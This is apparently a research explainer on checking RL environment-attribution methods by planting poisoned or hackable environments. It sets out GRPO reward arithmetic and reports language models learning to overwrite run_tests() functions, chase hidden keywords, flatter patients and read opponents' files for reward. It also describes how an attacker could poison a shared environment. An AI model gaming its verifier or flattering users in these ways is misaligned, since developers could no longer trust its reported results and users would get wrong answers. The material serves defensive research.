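# Testing environment attribution methods on deliberately planted poisoned environments

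## Why attribution methods are tested on causes planted by the tester

Environment attribution means finding out which parts of a language model's reinforcement learning caused a particular behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers draw the tasks from many sources at once, and the finished model sometimes does something nobody wanted, such as rewriting a test instead of fixing the program that failed it. An attribution method takes that behavior and ranks the training data by how much each part contributed to it. The ranking is hard to verify, and the most direct check is to put a known bad source into the training mix and see whether the method finds it.

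### One coding task, four rollouts

In this field, an environment is a source of training tasks together with the program or model that rewards the answers. For example, the tasks in an environment might be to write short Python functions, including one that finds the median of a list of numbers. The verifier is the part of the environment that checks an answer and sets its reward. In this example, it runs a file of tests and gives 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The model attempts the task several times, and each complete attempt is a rollout.

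Training then has to turn rewards into changes to the model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed an algorithm for this called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout only with the other rollouts on the same task. If a group of G rollouts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

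$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable. The table shows this for four rollouts on the median task, once with a test file the model cannot change and once with one it can overwrite.

| What the model did | Reward, read-only tests | Advantage | Reward, writable tests | Advantage |
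|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a correct function | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| Overwrote the tests so that anything passes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Forgot lists of even length | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrote code that crashes | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

If the model can edit the tests, tampering with them earns the same advantage as writing a correct function. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the environment instead of doing the task. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rewarded rollouts a larger advantage when they are rare. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question, and if only one of the 64 earns the reward, its advantage is close to 8.

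Now suppose all four rollouts overwrite the tests. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all four fail. *RePO* (2025) notes that such groups are common when tasks are much too easy or much too hard, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group can therefore drop out of the update even if most of its answers were wrong. (Many versions of GRPO also penalize drift from a reference model, and that penalty still acts on the group.) So the model learns from a flaw only while some rollouts exploit it and others miss it. By the time every rollout exploits it and the logs look alarming, the learning has already happened.

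### Poisoned by an attacker, or hackable by accident

A writable test file can get into an environment by accident, because someone forgot to set a file permission. Someone who contributes tasks to a shared collection may also plant one so that models learn tampering, in which case the environment is poisoned. An attacker could instead add a small bonus for every solution that imports a particular software package.

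*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) reproduces the accidental sort in a small laboratory environment, where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or manipulate the program that tests its answer. A script can check the arithmetic separately, so the experimenter sees both the reward the model received (whether the tests passed) and the reward it deserved (whether the answer is correct). The gap between the two is the rate of hacking.

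Intent matters when deciding which supplier to stop trusting, but it does not affect the training update. GRPO receives a number for each rollout and no information about why the verifier produced it, so a permission left in by accident has the same effect on the model as a malicious one if both reward the same rollouts. The same test can therefore cover both cases. The tester adds a flaw, trains the model, and checks whether the method identifies the environment that contains it. However, an attacker can make a flaw harder to find by limiting it to a few tasks or making its effects look ordinary, so a method that catches careless flaws may still miss hidden ones.

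### Four families of attribution method

Leave-out retraining means training again without chosen data or environments and measuring how the behavior changes. It comes closest to what most people mean by a cause, but it takes a lot of compute. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) estimate in *TRAK* that a thorough version, which trains on many random subsets and fits a score to every example, may need tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models. There are far fewer environments than examples, but each retraining is a whole reinforcement learning run. Leave-out retraining can also miss the effect of duplicated data. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that deleting one of several near-copies probably changes nothing, even though the copies together matter. Similarly, if two coding environments are built from one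 template and have the same writable test file, each could appear to have no effect when the tester leaves out one at a time.

Gradient methods replace the retraining with a calculation. A gradient records, for every parameter of the model, how a small change in that parameter would change a loss, meaning a measure of error. The method of Garima and colleagues, TracIn, starts from one training step. Training on an example z with step size η moves the parameters w by −η∇ℓ(w, z). To a first approximation, the loss on some other example z′ then falls by η times the inner product of the two gradients. The score adds this up over the whole run. If gₜ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at step t, ηₜ the step size at that step, and U(z) the set of steps that used z, then:

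$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t \in U(z)} \eta_t \,\langle g_t(z),\, g_t(z') \rangle$$

Here z′ is the target, meaning the example or measurement of the behavior that the method has to explain, such as a transcript in which the model overwrites a test file. A positive score means that training on z made the target more likely. Garima and colleagues compared the approximation with the actual change in loss at each step on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. Replaying every step of a long run is impractical, so the usual version adds up inner products at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this shortcut may reduce accuracy.

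The formula fits GRPO. Ignoring GRPO's limits on large updates, a rollout's training loss is its advantage times the negative log-probability of its text. The advantage therefore multiplies the whole score, and a rollout from a group with equal rewards correctly scores zero. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies the idea to language models trained with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The method computes a gradient for each rollout, takes its inner product with the average gradient on a set of human-preferred solutions, and discards rollouts with negative scores before the update. Accuracy rose on nearly all of the paper's benchmarks, which supports the filter but doesn't establish that any particular discarded rollout was harmful.

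Influence functions and TRAK are two other common gradient methods. Influence functions estimate how the target would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, by inserting the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives between the two gradients. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection, approximates the network with a much simpler model for which the effect of removing an example is easy to compute, and averages over several trained models. TracIn measures something slightly different from influence functions. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that TracIn holds the training set fixed and follows the model's parameters through the run, whereas earlier methods estimate what a changed training set would have produced.

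Activation-based ranking uses the model's activations, the long vectors of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. In the simplest form, the tester collects activations from examples with and without the behavior, finds a direction that separates them, and ranks the training data by how far its activations lie along that direction. This takes one pass through the model per rollout and no retraining. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used activations to trace a behavior of the model OLMo 2 to contaminated preference data that nobody had planted, but they did not test reinforcement learning.

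The attribution methods that need the least compute work from the text. A search can list every rollout that writes to a test file, and a second language model can judge rollouts, or the verifier's source code, for anything likely to teach the behavior. More sophisticated methods have to do better than these, which may be impossible when the plant is obvious. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a nonsense word, and a plain string match nearly reproduced the answer key.

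### From rollout scores to an environment score

Attribution methods score different units. Leave-out retraining can score a whole environment directly by removing it. Gradient methods, activation methods and text search usually score single rollouts. Some gradient methods score a training step, meaning one update of the model, because the developer saved only the combined gradient of the whole batch. Every rollout in that step then has the same score, so if a batch mixes rollouts from twenty environments, step scores cannot separate them. *SimHack* (2026) looks for individual prompts likely to set off reward hacking. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores single recorded actions within one round of training, and *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends that approach across later rounds.

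To decide which environment to repair, one has to combine the rollout scores, and the default is to add them up. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *dattri* that most attribution methods are additive, meaning that they treat a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) expresses TracIn for a whole dataset as such a sum, and cites a warning that a few examples with unusually large gradients can inflate the total.

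An environment's size also distorts its total score. Suppose a mathematics environment supplies 10,000 rollouts with an average score of 0.001, and a coding environment supplies 500 with an average of 0.015. The mathematics environment ranks first by sum, 10 to 7.5, but the coding environment's mean is fifteen times higher. The sum corresponds to leave-out retraining, since removing an environment removes all of its rollouts. The mean is more useful to an engineer looking for a broken verifier. Either can hide a flaw that affects one task in twenty, so it makes sense to check each environment's highest-scoring rollouts too.

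### Data that resemble a behavior and data that caused it

A ranking full of plausible entries can still be wrong, because data can resemble a behavior without having taught it to the model. In the median task, when all four rollouts overwrite the tests, each one perfectly resembles the unwanted behavior, but the model learns nothing from them in that update. Similarly, a sound environment might ask the model to repair outdated test files. A text search for test edits would rank that environment at the top, even though its edits are legitimate.

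Rollouts that show no trace of tampering may also contribute to a hack. An honest rollout that fails alongside a successful hack receives a negative advantage, which makes honest attempts less probable and so may make the hack more likely. An environment that rewards confident nonsense in essays might conceivably teach a general habit of satisfying the checker, which could then appear in code.

Park and colleagues make the same point about images, where two pictures can look alike without either having much influence on how the model classifies the other. Gradient methods have an advantage over text search here because their scores depend on the reward. But an inner product of gradients is also a kind of similarity, and when Park and colleagues compared gradient agreement and influence functions with the results of retraining neural networks, neither predicted those results well.

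### Why the tester supplies the answer

After a real training run, a developer has the model, the behavior and the logs, but the logs don't show which environment was responsible. Reading the top of the ranking to see whether it looks convincing can mislead, as the repaired-tests example shows, and Park and colleagues call that kind of inspection subjective and unreliable. The cause may also lie outside the environments. Khalifa found that when as little as 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed reward hacking, models learned it there and it resurfaced during reinforcement learning.

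Testers can avoid this problem by planting a cause, an approach that predates its use on environments. Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and ranked every image by its influence on the model's loss on that same image. They could grade the ranking because they had introduced the wrong labels themselves. TracIn placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking, while two rival methods placed fewer than half there. Deng and colleagues later ran a similar test with a different network and only 5,000 of the images, and only TRAK did better than chance. A method's performance on a planted test can therefore change with the setting.

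The label test is also easier than the one environments call for. A wrong label is wrong whether or not it changed anything the model does, so finding it amounts to spotting odd data. Environment attribution has to explain a particular behavior, and for that the tester must know that the planted flaw produced it. Hence a longer procedure:

1. Plant. The tester adds a known flaw or a poisoned reward to a few environments and leaves the others alone. The altered ones are the planted environments, the unaltered ones in the same run are the clean environments, and the list of which is which is the answer key.
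2. Train a model on the whole mixture, saving the rollouts, rewards and checkpoints that the attribution method will need, and check that the unwanted behavior appears on tasks outside the training set.
3. Confirm the cause. The model may never have found the planted flaw, and a clean environment may have had a flaw of its own. The tester therefore retrains without the plants and, for comparison, without a similar amount of clean data. The behavior should drop when the plants are gone and persist when only clean data are.
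4. Rank. Whoever runs the attribution method gets the behavior and the saved records, without the answer key, and returns the environments in order of suspicion.
5. Score the ranking against the key. What matters in practice is how many plants appear among the few environments that a team has time to inspect, and whether a random order or a simple text search would have done as well.
6. Repeat with new seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, and two runs on identical environments can differ in how strongly the model learns the behavior, or in whether it finds the flaw at all.

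## Planting a hackable environment and confirming that it caused the behavior

If the model never learned to exploit the planted flaw, or picked up the behavior elsewhere, an attribution method is right to rank the planted environments last, but it will score badly on the test. So before grading any method, the tester has to choose a flaw that the model will find, check that the model found it, and retrain to show that the behavior depends on it.

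### Keywords, overwritable tests, biased judges and flattery

The simplest plant is a rewarded keyword. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes the company's own experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, which wrote short texts under rules such as using no commas. A visible reward measured how well the text kept the rules, and a hidden reward paid for an unrelated word such as "silver". With w as the weight on the hidden part, the model received:

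$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}}$$

The rewarded word is either in the text or not, so nobody has to judge whether a rollout hacked. A run takes about half an hour and costs less than a dollar, so a tester can afford many seeds. The weakness is that a text search finds the word immediately, as it did with Nautiyal's nonsense word. A tester can make the problem harder by using the method to explain a side effect instead. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, although "iron" was not rewarded.

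Overwritable tests work like the writable file in the median task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, 992 programming problems from LeetCode. Each prompt mentioned that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". If the model's answer defined a function with that name, that function replaced the environment's own. Passing the model's tests earned 3 points, the same as a correct solution, and code that compiled earned another 0.5 in either case. The experimenters checked every answer against the original tests, so they knew which rollouts contained hacks.

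The model learned the hack in all ten of their runs on this problem set. *Steering RL Training* (2025), where the same researchers described an earlier version, has clearer before-and-after figures, from three seeds. The untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps, it hacked on 79% of the evaluation problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but still overwrote the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports similar rates of 79.0% for Qwen3-4B and 75.2% for the larger Qwen3-8B in a LeetCode hacking environment.

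Many tasks have no tests to run, so a second language model, the judge, scores the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a known bias to such a judge. In their testbed, CHERRL, the reward is the judge's ordinary score, plus a bonus α if the answer contains a favored feature. They tried four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Because the testbed logs the ordinary score separately, a tester can see it stall or fall while the total reward keeps rising.

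A judge can also give partial credit for flattery. The second environment of Wong and colleagues contains patients' medical questions, each followed by a leading question that suggests a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions are wrong. An answer scores 1 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer, 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient, and 0 otherwise. The correct answer always scores highest, but on questions that are too hard for the model, half credit reinforces flattery as strongly as full credit would. This is because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If no rollout in a group is correct, and some score 0.5 while the rest score 0, the advantages are the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0.

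Qwen3-4B learned to flatter, but the untrained model already flattered sometimes, so the tester has to measure an increase in the behavior, not just its presence. When Wong and colleagues used their best monitors to penalize or discard flattering answers, the rate fell by 22 to 23 points, back to the level of models trained without the loophole, so the loophole had added roughly that much. The models also began to say "You're absolutely right" more often and to overstate how serious a condition was, although the reward did not directly encourage either.

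*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a mock file system to a collection of text games for agents that use tools. The files contain one or more of four planted flaws: the solution to the puzzle, a bug in the game's source code, the opponent's instructions, or a file through which a player can change what the opponent reads. A program flags any use of them, so the test needs no judge. Across twelve finished models, the share of trajectories (each a series of three games) with at least one hack averaged 17.2%, ranging from 3.8% for tampering with the opponent's input to 34.8% for the bug. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of trajectories, while five of the twelve models never did. Roth and colleagues did not train any models, so their testbed provides planted flaws and starting rates but no evidence yet about which hacks reinforcement learning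 makes more common.

### How large, how long and how often

Reinforcement learning can only amplify a hack that the model first finds by chance. Qwen3-4B initially attempts the hack in 0.09% of rollouts, or about once every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. If the flawed environment supplied only a twentieth of the rollouts, the model would attempt the hack about once every 87 steps, or fewer than five times in a 400-step run. Wong and colleagues, Khalifa, Wang and colleagues, and Prime Intellect all trained on one flawed environment at a time, but testing environment attribution requires mixing flawed environments with clean ones. A tester who reuses one of these flaws in a mixture has to give it a large share of the rollouts, train for longer, or pick a flaw that the model finds more often by chance.

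Prime Intellect tested how a word's starting rate affects how fast it spreads by rewarding different words in the forest stories. "Forgotten", which appeared in 7.8% of stories before training, reached half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps, and "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% and still rising when the run ended at step 100. Even a rare hack can therefore become common, but it takes longer, so a tester who stops early may wrongly conclude that the plant failed.

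The difficulty of the honest task matters too, and GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why. If rewards are 1 or 0 and a share p of the group earns the reward, each rewarded rollout has the advantage:

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

If a hack is the only success in a group of 16 rollouts, p = 1/16 and its advantage is 3.9. If seven honest rollouts also succeed, the hack's advantage falls to 1, and each honest solution gets the same advantage. The results of Wong and colleagues fit this. On their standard problems, 20% of which the untrained model solved, every run learned the hack. On an easier set, where the untrained model solved 49%, only 60% of runs learned it, and they took about 70 steps longer.

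When tasks are so easy that every rollout satisfies the visible reward, only the hidden reward still separates the rollouts. Prime Intellect's model adopted the hidden word by step 38 when the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy and by step 47 when they were trivial, but only by step 77 when it could improve gradually. So if the tester wants the model to learn a plant, it helps to attach the plant to tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always passes.

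The size of the bonus seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues varied α from 0.3 to 1.0, and with larger bonuses the model found the biases earlier but in the same order. Once exploitation of a bias was established, the size of the bonus barely affected how fast it increased. For example, exploitation of the format bias took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the value of α.

A planted flaw can also be active for only part of the run. Nautiyal gave the bonus only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps, so the test could check whether a method identified the right period as well as the right rollouts. But a short window may close before the model learns the behavior. In CHERRL, self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear in both of the runs that rewarded it, so a model would probably not have learned it in a 200-step window.

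Within the window, the tester decides how many rollouts can earn the bonus. Nautiyal made half of them eligible at random, so rewards still differ within a group after every rollout contains the keyword, and the group stays in the update. But two rollouts with identical text can then receive opposite advantages, and no method could determine from the text which one the tester rewarded. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead limits the flaw by task. It uses six toy environments for a 135-million-parameter model, and only some prompts in each are hackable. Limiting the flaw this way gives the method a pattern it can detect and leaves most tasks sound.

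With a single planted environment, the attribution method either finds it or doesn't. Planting several gives a finer score, but each gets a smaller share of the training run, and the experimenters must check separately that the model learned each hack.

### Flaws that models fail to learn

Planting a flaw does not guarantee that the model learns to exploit it. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes the group's testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier runs alongside for comparison. The group tried many variations of reinforcement learning on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3. The models learned the hacks very slowly or not at all unless the group explicitly prompted them to look for hacks. In the run the paper shows, the gap between the flawed and the secure reward grew five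 times more slowly than the reward itself.

It is unclear why these models resisted when the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite tests in all ten runs. One plausible reason is that Wong and colleagues offered the same trick on every problem and named the function to overwrite in every prompt, while EleutherAI spread the opportunities over 26 tricks, and practice on one may not have helped with the others. EleutherAI similarly suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to the next. After supervised training on 13 kinds of exploit, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used new kinds about 25% of the time without being asked to, while Qwen3 32B did so less than 5% of the time.

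CHERRL also had failures. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The model hacked in only six of the eight combinations. The table gives the step at which hacking began and an odds ratio for the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the favored feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

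| Favored feature | Task set | Early odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | VerInstruct | not given | no hacking |
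| Fixed format | HealthBench | not given | no hacking |

Within each task set, the model found a bias sooner if the favored feature already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary reward then reinforces the feature along with the good answer, long before the bonus makes much difference. They guess that the features in the two failures were too rare. Six runs can't establish either explanation, but the ratio is easy to compute from a short trial run, and a tester could use it to choose which bias to plant.

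The choice of model also matters. Khalifa trained eight models on Countdown-Code, where a model can edit both the arithmetic puzzle and its test. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

To show that the model learned to exploit the planted flaw, the tester should measure the behavior on tasks outside the training set in the model before training, the model after training, and a model trained without the flaw. Wong and colleagues also changed the name of the test function during evaluation to check that the model had not just memorized one string. The threshold for "learned" is a convention. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked once hacking rollouts outnumber correct ones, while *SimHack* dates the onset of hacking to the first step where at least half of the rollouts hack. These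 criteria can give different results, so it is best to choose one before training.

A planted environment that fails this check did not cause the behavior, so the answer key should not list it as a cause. It can still serve as a decoy, because a method that relies only on the verifier's source code will flag the flaw even though the model learned nothing from it.

### How a supervised warm-up adds a second cause

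When models don't discover a planted hack, testers usually add a short supervised warm-up. Before reinforcement learning starts, they train the model to imitate a few examples of the hack, so that some rollouts will contain it from the beginning. Khalifa warmed models up on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to be hacks. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not hacked under reinforcement learning alone, then hacked in over 96% of its answers in the final evaluation. The warm-up doesn't always work, since Llama-3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero after the same training.

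The warm-up also gives the behavior a second cause, outside the environments. Nautiyal introduced the nonsense word with ten examples and found that removing the rewarded rollouts lowered the behavior on all three seeds, while removing random ones had no effect. On one seed, however, the word still appeared in about 65% of probes after the rewarded rollouts were removed. An attribution method that attributed all of the behavior in that run to the environments would be wrong.

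The two causes can also depend on each other. Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked after the warm-up alone and did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but the two together raised its hacking rate above 96%. Removing either one removes almost all of the hacking, so their separate effects add up to nearly twice the total, and the tester cannot assign a fixed percentage to the flawed environment. The tester can only say that the environment mattered given the warm-up, and only if every run in the comparison had the same warm-up.

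A warm-up may also determine which hack the model learns. Khalifa's warmed-up 7B model almost always rewrote the test file. The 3B model that learned to hack without a warm-up left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Since these are different models, the warm-up might not be the reason they hacked differently. But if the 7B model copied its method from the warm-up examples, a ranking of environments can't explain why it chose that method.

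Some testers supply the knowledge in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes the hacks either in the prompt or in synthetic documents on which the model trains before reinforcement learning. A hint in the prompt does not change the starting weights, and the tester can drop it during evaluation, but its effect is hard to predict. When Prime Intellect told the 1B model that it was allowed to optimize for any scoring pattern, hacking took off at step 51 instead of step 64. A 3B model given the same permission did not hack within 100 steps, whereas hacking took off at step 66 without the permission. The cleanest option is a flaw that the model finds without help, which was one of the design criteria in *Steering RL Training*.

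### Retraining without the plants

Even when the hack appears after training and not before, something else in the mixture might have taught it. To confirm the cause, the tester trains at least three versions of the model from the same starting point: one on the full mixture, one without the plants, and one without an equal number of randomly chosen clean environments. If H is the hacking rate on held-out tasks, the effect of the plants and the effect of the random removal are:

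$$\Delta_{\text{plants}} = H_{\text{full}} - H_{\text{without plants}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{random}} = H_{\text{full}} - H_{\text{without random clean}}$$

The plants pass if the first is large and the second is close to zero. The random removal serves as a control because taking anything out of the mixture changes the rest of the run. If the tester simply drops the plants' rollouts, training is shorter, and hacking may be lower only because the model had less time to discover it. So every version should get the same number of steps and the same number of rollouts per step, with extra tasks from the remaining environments to fill the gap. Those environments then make up more of the run, but this happens in both reduced versions, so comparing them largely cancels the effect.

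The cancellation works only if the removed clean environments resemble the plants in size, subject and difficulty. Difficulty matters most, because easier problems reduced hacking in Wong and colleagues' runs. If the plants are hard coding tasks and the random draw removes easy mathematics, the two reduced mixtures differ in more than whether they contain the flaw. A stratified draw, which removes a clean environment of the same type for each plant, is safer than a purely random one.

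The tester can also repair the planted environments instead of removing them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains its control models on a copy of the hackable coding environment with every vulnerability patched, and Wong and colleagues also compare against a version without the loophole. Because repair keeps the tasks and changes only the flaw, it shows whether the flaw caused the behavior, while removal shows whether the environment as a whole did. The answers can differ, for instance if difficult coding problems make the model more inclined to hack wherever it can. A developer deciding whether to fix a verifier or drop a supplier would want both results.

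All of this needs several seeds, because many runs either learn a hack almost completely or not at all. On the easier problems of Wong and colleagues, 40% of runs never hacked even though the loophole was open throughout. If a plant were that unreliable and removing it had no effect, a single run without it would still have a 40% chance of showing no hacking, and the tester would wrongly confirm the plant as the cause. The chance that none of the runs hack falls to 6.4% with three runs and about 1% with five. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also describes variability across runs as a difficulty in its field. Listing the result of every run is more informative than giving an average, since an average of 40% could mean that every run hacked moderately or that two runs in five hacked completely.

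A tester who compares two versions at a single training step can mistake a delay in hacking for its prevention. In *SimHack*, for example, acting on the prompts that contributed most to hacking delayed it in later training runs. Comparing hacking rates throughout training, or training some runs for longer, helps avoid this mistake. Wong and colleagues continued their runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes, which suggests that most of the runs that had not hacked by step 400 were not about to start.

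The compute required is manageable at small scale. One run of the overwritable-tests environment in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. Running four versions (full, without plants, without random clean environments, and with repaired plants) on five seeds each would take 20 such runs, or about 240 GPU-hours. For a large model trained on hundreds of environments, even one extra run may take too much compute, so most planted tests use small models.

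### When any one plant is enough

Removing all the planted environments together shows that the group mattered, but removing them one at a time to measure how much each contributed can give a badly wrong answer. In an invented example of this problem, three coding environments, A, B and C, come from the same template and have the same overwritable tests. Each hacking rate is the average over several seeds.

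| Plants left in the mixture | Hacking rate | Drop from the full run |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40% | – |
| Any two of them | 38% | 2 points |
| None | 2% | 38 points |

Removing any one plant lowers hacking by 2 points, which could easily be chance. A tester who relied on single removals would conclude that A, B and C were all harmless, although together they account for 38 of the 40 points. The three single effects add up to only 6 points. The other 32 don't show up because each single removal leaves two plants in place, which are enough to teach the hack.

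Khalifa's results suggest that this is a realistic worry. In one experiment, Khalifa kept the warm-up at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80% of the time at all three doses, and the dose affected only how quickly it reached that rate. For that model, removing half or even three quarters of the bad examples would have changed the final rate very little. Qwen2.5-3B, however, leveled off at about 19% with the lowest dose, well below its rate at the higher doses. These were supervised examples, not environments, but the results show that a behavior can saturate and that whether it does depends on the model.

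The tester can detect redundancy by adding plants to the clean mixture as well as removing them from the poisoned one. If A, B and C each produce a hacking rate of 35% alone, then each is sufficient and none is necessary. The tester can also average each plant's contribution over every order in which the three could join the mixture. This average, called the Shapley value, gives each plant an equal third of the 38 points here, or 12.7. But it requires training on all eight combinations of the three plants, and ten plants would have 1,024 combinations. In practice it is easier to confirm copies of one flaw as a group and list them that way in the answer key. Alternatively, the tester can give each plant a different flaw that leads to a different behavior, so that no plant is redundant.

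Redundant plants can also make two sound attribution methods disagree. Suppose the model happens to discover the hack in A. By the time it has seen many tasks from B and C, it hacks all of them, so every rollout in a group earns the same reward and those groups drop out of the update. A gradient method that follows this run will correctly give A nearly all the credit. Leave-out retraining will also be correct in giving A only 2 points, because the model would have learned the hack from B or C if A were absent. If the answer key comes from leave-out retraining, the gradient method will score worse even though its attribution is accurate for this run.

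### Clean environments that also reward the hack

In the answer key, "clean" means only that the tester did not add a flaw. Suppose the mixture contains an ordinary coding environment that also names its test function run_tests() and loads it before the model's code. At first this does no harm, because almost no rollout tries to overwrite the function. Once the model has learned to overwrite it in a planted environment, it can do the same here, and the clean environment then reinforces the hack. An attribution method that ranks this environment near the top is correct, but the result is scored as a false alarm under the answer key.

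Both parts of this scenario have some support. Khalifa found that models that had learned to hack in Countdown-Code also exploited visible test cases in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems they had not trained on. Environments also often have flaws that nobody planted. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check a proposed fix. For 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference fix, and a stronger attacker raised this rate to 57.8%. Rajan also examined 873 attempts from the training of an open coding agent, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes that still earned the reward.

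Labels can also be false positives. In EleutherAI's testbed, many apparent hacks were real attempts at the task that had bugs but passed because the flawed verifier had too few tests. Counting every gap between the flawed and the secure reward as hacking will overstate how well the model learned the planted exploit, so testers need to check that the rollouts use it.

Before training, the tester can try each planted exploit against every clean environment and repair or drop any that reward it. During training, a secure verifier can run alongside the one that sets the reward, as in EleutherAI's design, and log how often each environment rewards a hack. If a clean environment starts rewarding hacks only after hacking has become common in the planted ones, retraining without the planted environments helps to classify it. If hacking then stays near zero, the clean environment could not start the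 behavior in those runs and only strengthened it when the planted ones were present. If hacking persists, the mixture already contained a cause before the tester added the planted environments. Either way, the clean environment needs a separate label, such as "flawed but not planted". The tester has to assign that label before seeing any method's ranking, because afterwards it would be easy to excuse false alarms by finding flaws in the environments it ranked highly.

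## Measuring how many planted environments are found within a review budget

Once retraining has confirmed the plants, the tester can grade the method's ranking against the answer key. A developer using the ranking would only get through the first few entries, because checking an environment means reading its verifier, trying its tasks and looking through rollouts. The grade should therefore depend mainly on how many plants fall within the review budget, which is the number of environments the developer's team can inspect.

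### Recall, precision and lift

Suppose a training run uses N environments, of which m are plants, and the team can inspect the top k. If h of those k are plants, then:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{h}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{h/k}{m/N}$$

Recall at a budget is the share of planted environments that the team inspects within that budget. Precision is the share of inspected environments that were planted, and lift is that precision divided by the average precision of inspecting in random order.

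With 200 environments, five of them planted, and a review budget of ten, a random ranking puts 10 × 5/200 = 0.25 planted environments in the top ten on average, so its expected recall is 5%. It still puts at least one there about 23% of the time, so finding one in a single run is weak evidence that a method works. Precision can't exceed 50%, because at most five of the ten reviewed environments can be planted.

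Suppose a method puts four of the five plants in its top ten. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 40%, and its lift is 0.40/0.025 = 16, out of a possible 20. In a mixture of only 50 environments, the same four plants in the top ten would give a lift of 4, so lifts from mixtures of different sizes are not comparable.

Precision may also understate how useful the list is, because some of the six false alarms may have real flaws. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks that AI agents do in a computer terminal. When prompted to cheat, three leading models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. At the 22% rate, one of the six false alarms would probably be exploitable. It therefore makes sense to report precision twice, once against the answer key and once without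 any environments the tester had already labeled "flawed but not planted".

### Why a budget suits an audit better than an average

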